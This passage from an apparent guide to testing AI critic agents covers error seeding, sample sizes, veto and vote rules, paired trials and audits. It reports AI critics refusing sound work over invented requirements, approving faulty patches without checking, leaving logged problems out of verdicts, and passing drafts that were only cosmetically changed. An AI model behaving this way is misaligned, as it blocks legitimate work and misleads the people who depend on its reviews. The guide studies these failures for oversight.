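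Older research on software tests found a bias in the other direction. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), faults planted by hand can make a set of tests look worse at finding faults than it is. So there is no standard correction.

The method of planting errors matters too. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes one way to judge artificial bugs by checking whether the tests that expose a real bug also detect them. On a measure of this kind, *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) reports a rate of up to 91.1% for bugs written by language models and 40.1–66.9% for those from older tools.

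The best source of flawed work is the team's own history, such as drafts that every critic passed but a user then rejected. These are also the hardest cases. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 real patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed them at three effort settings each, and every combination accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. A designer can use seeded errors to compare rules, then use a smaller set of real errors to check whether the resulting false acceptance rate is far too low.

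Wrong labels can distort the result as much as unrealistic errors. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly faulty circuits were sound and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels and changed 11. They rechecked every label because rechecking just those the reviewer disagreed with could only have made the reviewer look better.

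### Recording the verdicts

Each critic should judge every item before it learns what the others decided. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), guidance for the Australian government, recommends this blind voting because agents tend to drift towards an apparent consensus. The record should include the critic's full response and the versions of the model and prompt, with any technical failure listed as a separate outcome.

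The form of the response has to stay fixed, because Jin and Chen found that even asking for an explanation can change the error rates. In Mahmud's tests, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average for three models that gave short answers. Asking the models to trace the logic after giving a verdict didn't help. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict first and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation.

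Tests should also score the reasons given for a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but identified the real fault in only 41%. In a team that revises its work, a refusal for the wrong reason leads the writer to change something that was already correct.

### How many items

The sound drafts give the false rejection rate. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the designer needs about

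$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

drafts. If the rate is around 10% and the margin is 3 points, *n* is about 384. A margin of 2 points takes about 864.

The designer often wants to show that a rule rarely misses flawed drafts. If the rule let through 1% of them, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. So 300 flawed drafts without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. One miss raises that limit to about 1.6%, and bringing it back down to 1% takes 473 drafts in total, with no further misses. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 faulty circuits, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.6% at the same confidence level.

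The limit applies only to errors like those in the set. If 50 of the 300 are errors that only the data critic can see, catching all 50 shows only that it misses fewer than about 6% of such errors. The drafts also have to be separate pieces of work, because the designer learns little more from ten versions of one report than from one.

### One table, every rule

The invented example below splits the sales reports in two, as Li and Hai did with their items, so that the designer can choose a rule on the first half and measure its loss on the second. Each half has 384 sound drafts and 300 flawed ones, of which 120 have an error in the code, 120 have a wrong figure and 60 answer the wrong question.

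| Critics that rejected the draft | Sound, first half | Flawed, first half | Sound, second half | Flawed, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 45 | 296 | 51 |
| Intent only | 48 | 15 | 45 | 18 |
| Data only | 12 | 78 | 15 | 74 |
| Code only | 10 | 81 | 12 | 79 |
| Code and data | 2 | 24 | 3 | 22 |
| Code and intent | 4 | 20 | 5 | 21 |
| Data and intent | 6 | 22 | 6 | 20 |
| All three | 2 | 15 | 2 | 15 |

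In everyday use, one draft in ten is bad. A wrong report takes four and a half hours to correct and a needless revision takes half an hour, so the cost ratio is 9 and κ is 1. The share of bad drafts has to come from everyday use because the designer chose how many flawed drafts to put in the test.

The designer can now score every rule by adding up rows. If all three critics must approve, only the first row passes. If two approvals are enough, the next three rows pass as well. The designer can also try rules that treat the critics differently, such as one that gives the code and data critics vetoes and lets the intent critic only advise.

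| Rule | Sound work blocked, first half | Flawed work passed, first half | Loss, first half | Loss, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 21.9% | 15.0% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Any two approve | 3.6% | 73.0% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Any one approves | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Code and data critics approve | 9.4% | 20.0% | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The majority vote does badly because most of these errors are visible to only one critic. In the first half, the code critic approved 53% of the flawed drafts and the data critic approved 54%. Both approved only 20%, compared with the 29% expected if their misses were independent, which is consistent with the critics catching different errors.

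Of the three *k*-of-*n* rules, unanimity has the lowest loss, but giving a veto to only the code and data critics lowers the loss further. The intent critic was the only one to object on 12.5% of sound drafts and 5% of flawed ones, so letting it block drafts on its own would reduce the loss only if κ were above 2.5.

On the second half, the chosen rule's loss rises from 0.29 to 0.34. Some rise is normal, because the rule that does best on one set of drafts usually does so partly by luck. Its loss is still 0.057 lower than unanimity's (95% confidence interval about 0.015 to 0.099). The break-even κ falls to about 2, so the two rules would be about equal if wrong reports took twice as long to correct.

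The average does not show one serious weakness. In the second half, 51 of the 60 reports that answered the wrong question got past the code and data critics. The intent critic's veto would have stopped at most 18 of them. The sensible decision is to give vetoes to the code and data critics, show the user the intent critic's objections, and rewrite that critic's prompt. The designer then needs to test the rewritten critic on new drafts, because the second half was already used to decide what to change.

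None of these rules would be suitable for the regulatory filing from the earlier examples, which has a κ of 11. Even unanimity would have a loss of about 2.1 on the second half, compared with a loss of 1 for refusing everything.

### A live trial for revisions

Stored verdicts apply only to the drafts the critics saw. Under a veto, more drafts go back to the writer, which may fix the fault, add a new one or just soften the wording, and none of those later drafts is in the store. Replaying the verdicts under a different rule is also valid only if the critics would have judged the same way under that rule. Replay can't reproduce a consensus reached by discussion, because the critics would have exchanged different messages.

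A *paired trial* runs the same tasks under both rules. The team writes one first draft per task, and the designer copies it into two workspaces. One copy goes through the veto and the other through the vote, with the same models, prompts and retry cap. People who don't know which rule applied grade the final versions. They also grade the first draft, which is what the team would have released without critics. The designer should record how many tasks were abandoned under each rule, and how much time and computing each rule used.

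The two runs for a task should take place close together, in random order, in case a hosted model changes. Shen and colleagues planned to do this with their Opus reviews, but 32 failed when the account reached its spending limit and had to run later, separately from the other reviews of the same patch. Reid and colleagues advise testing the assembled system, starting in a sandbox. They also advise repeating runs, because the same starting point can lead to different results, and suggest deliberately causing faults, such as corrupting a message between agents or making one agent unavailable.

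Tasks on which both arms get the same result don't help to separate the rules, so *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which they differ. In the trial by Shen and colleagues, Opus at high effort caught 13 wrong patches that it accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it caught at low effort. If effort made no difference, each of those 14 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of at least 13 to 1 in favour of high effort would occur about once in 1,100 trials.

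If the veto does better on 8% of tasks and the vote on 2%, a trial needs about 215 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the designer instead wants to show that the rule that is cheaper to run is at most slightly worse, they need to set the largest acceptable gap before the trial begins. Shen and colleagues chose 15 percentage points. Medium effort met that limit for Opus but not for the two smaller models. A margin that wide would be too generous for most high-stakes work.

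### What to watch in use

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| People uphold fewer of a critic's refusals | The critic objects to faults that don't exist, or the writer has improved |
| A critic never refuses | It approves without checking, or it no longer receives the work |
| A critic always refuses | Its replies are unreadable, or a criterion is impossible to meet |
| Retries per task rise | Objections are vague, two vetoes conflict, or the tasks have become harder |
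| Drafts pass after only cosmetic changes | The first refusal was wrong, or the critic has now missed a real fault |
| Users find more errors | The critics share a blind spot, or the acceptance criteria leave something out |

To audit refusals, a person checks whether the faults in a random sample are real, then compares the result with what the test predicted. If one draft in ten is bad, and a critic rejects 70% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones, the person should expect to uphold only about 44% of its refusals. The critic should refuse about 16% of all drafts, so the chance of it approving 50 in a row is about 1 in 6,000, and a run that long calls for an investigation.

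Recording why people overturn a refusal helps to fix the critic. Jin and Chen list invented requirements, imagined crashes, and complaints about speed or style among the reasons for mistaken refusals. A correct refusal can also rest on a poor reason. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small model rightly rejected a faulty patch after seeing warnings, such as one that the patch had changed a test file. Good patches carried the same kinds of warning, and the model rejected 75.5% of acceptable work when it was shown them.

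An audit of refusals doesn't reveal the errors a critic misses. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that 78.0% of the comments from one commercial code reviewer were useful, but that the reviewer detected only 8.1% of known defects. So people also need to check a random sample of approved work. User complaints can't replace this check. The designer can also plant errors in the normal flow of work, provided something reliably removes them before release. Reid and colleagues recommend the same test for the people who approve agents' work, whose attention may fade when they have too much to review.

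To catch cosmetic changes, a program can compare the rejected draft with the approved one and flag cases where the disputed passage is the same. When an error gets through, the critic's full log may show why. *ProReviewer* (2026), a system that reviews scientific papers, found 27% of planted errors. Some of the errors it missed appeared in its working log but not in its final review. A rule that every problem in the log must appear in the verdict might fix that fault, whereas more rereading wouldn't.

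The test needs repeating whenever a model, prompt or tool changes, even if the critics stay the same. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a checker's errors change as the system it checks improves, and recommends measuring them on that system's output. Seeded errors that matched last year's writer may include few of the mistakes a new writer makes.
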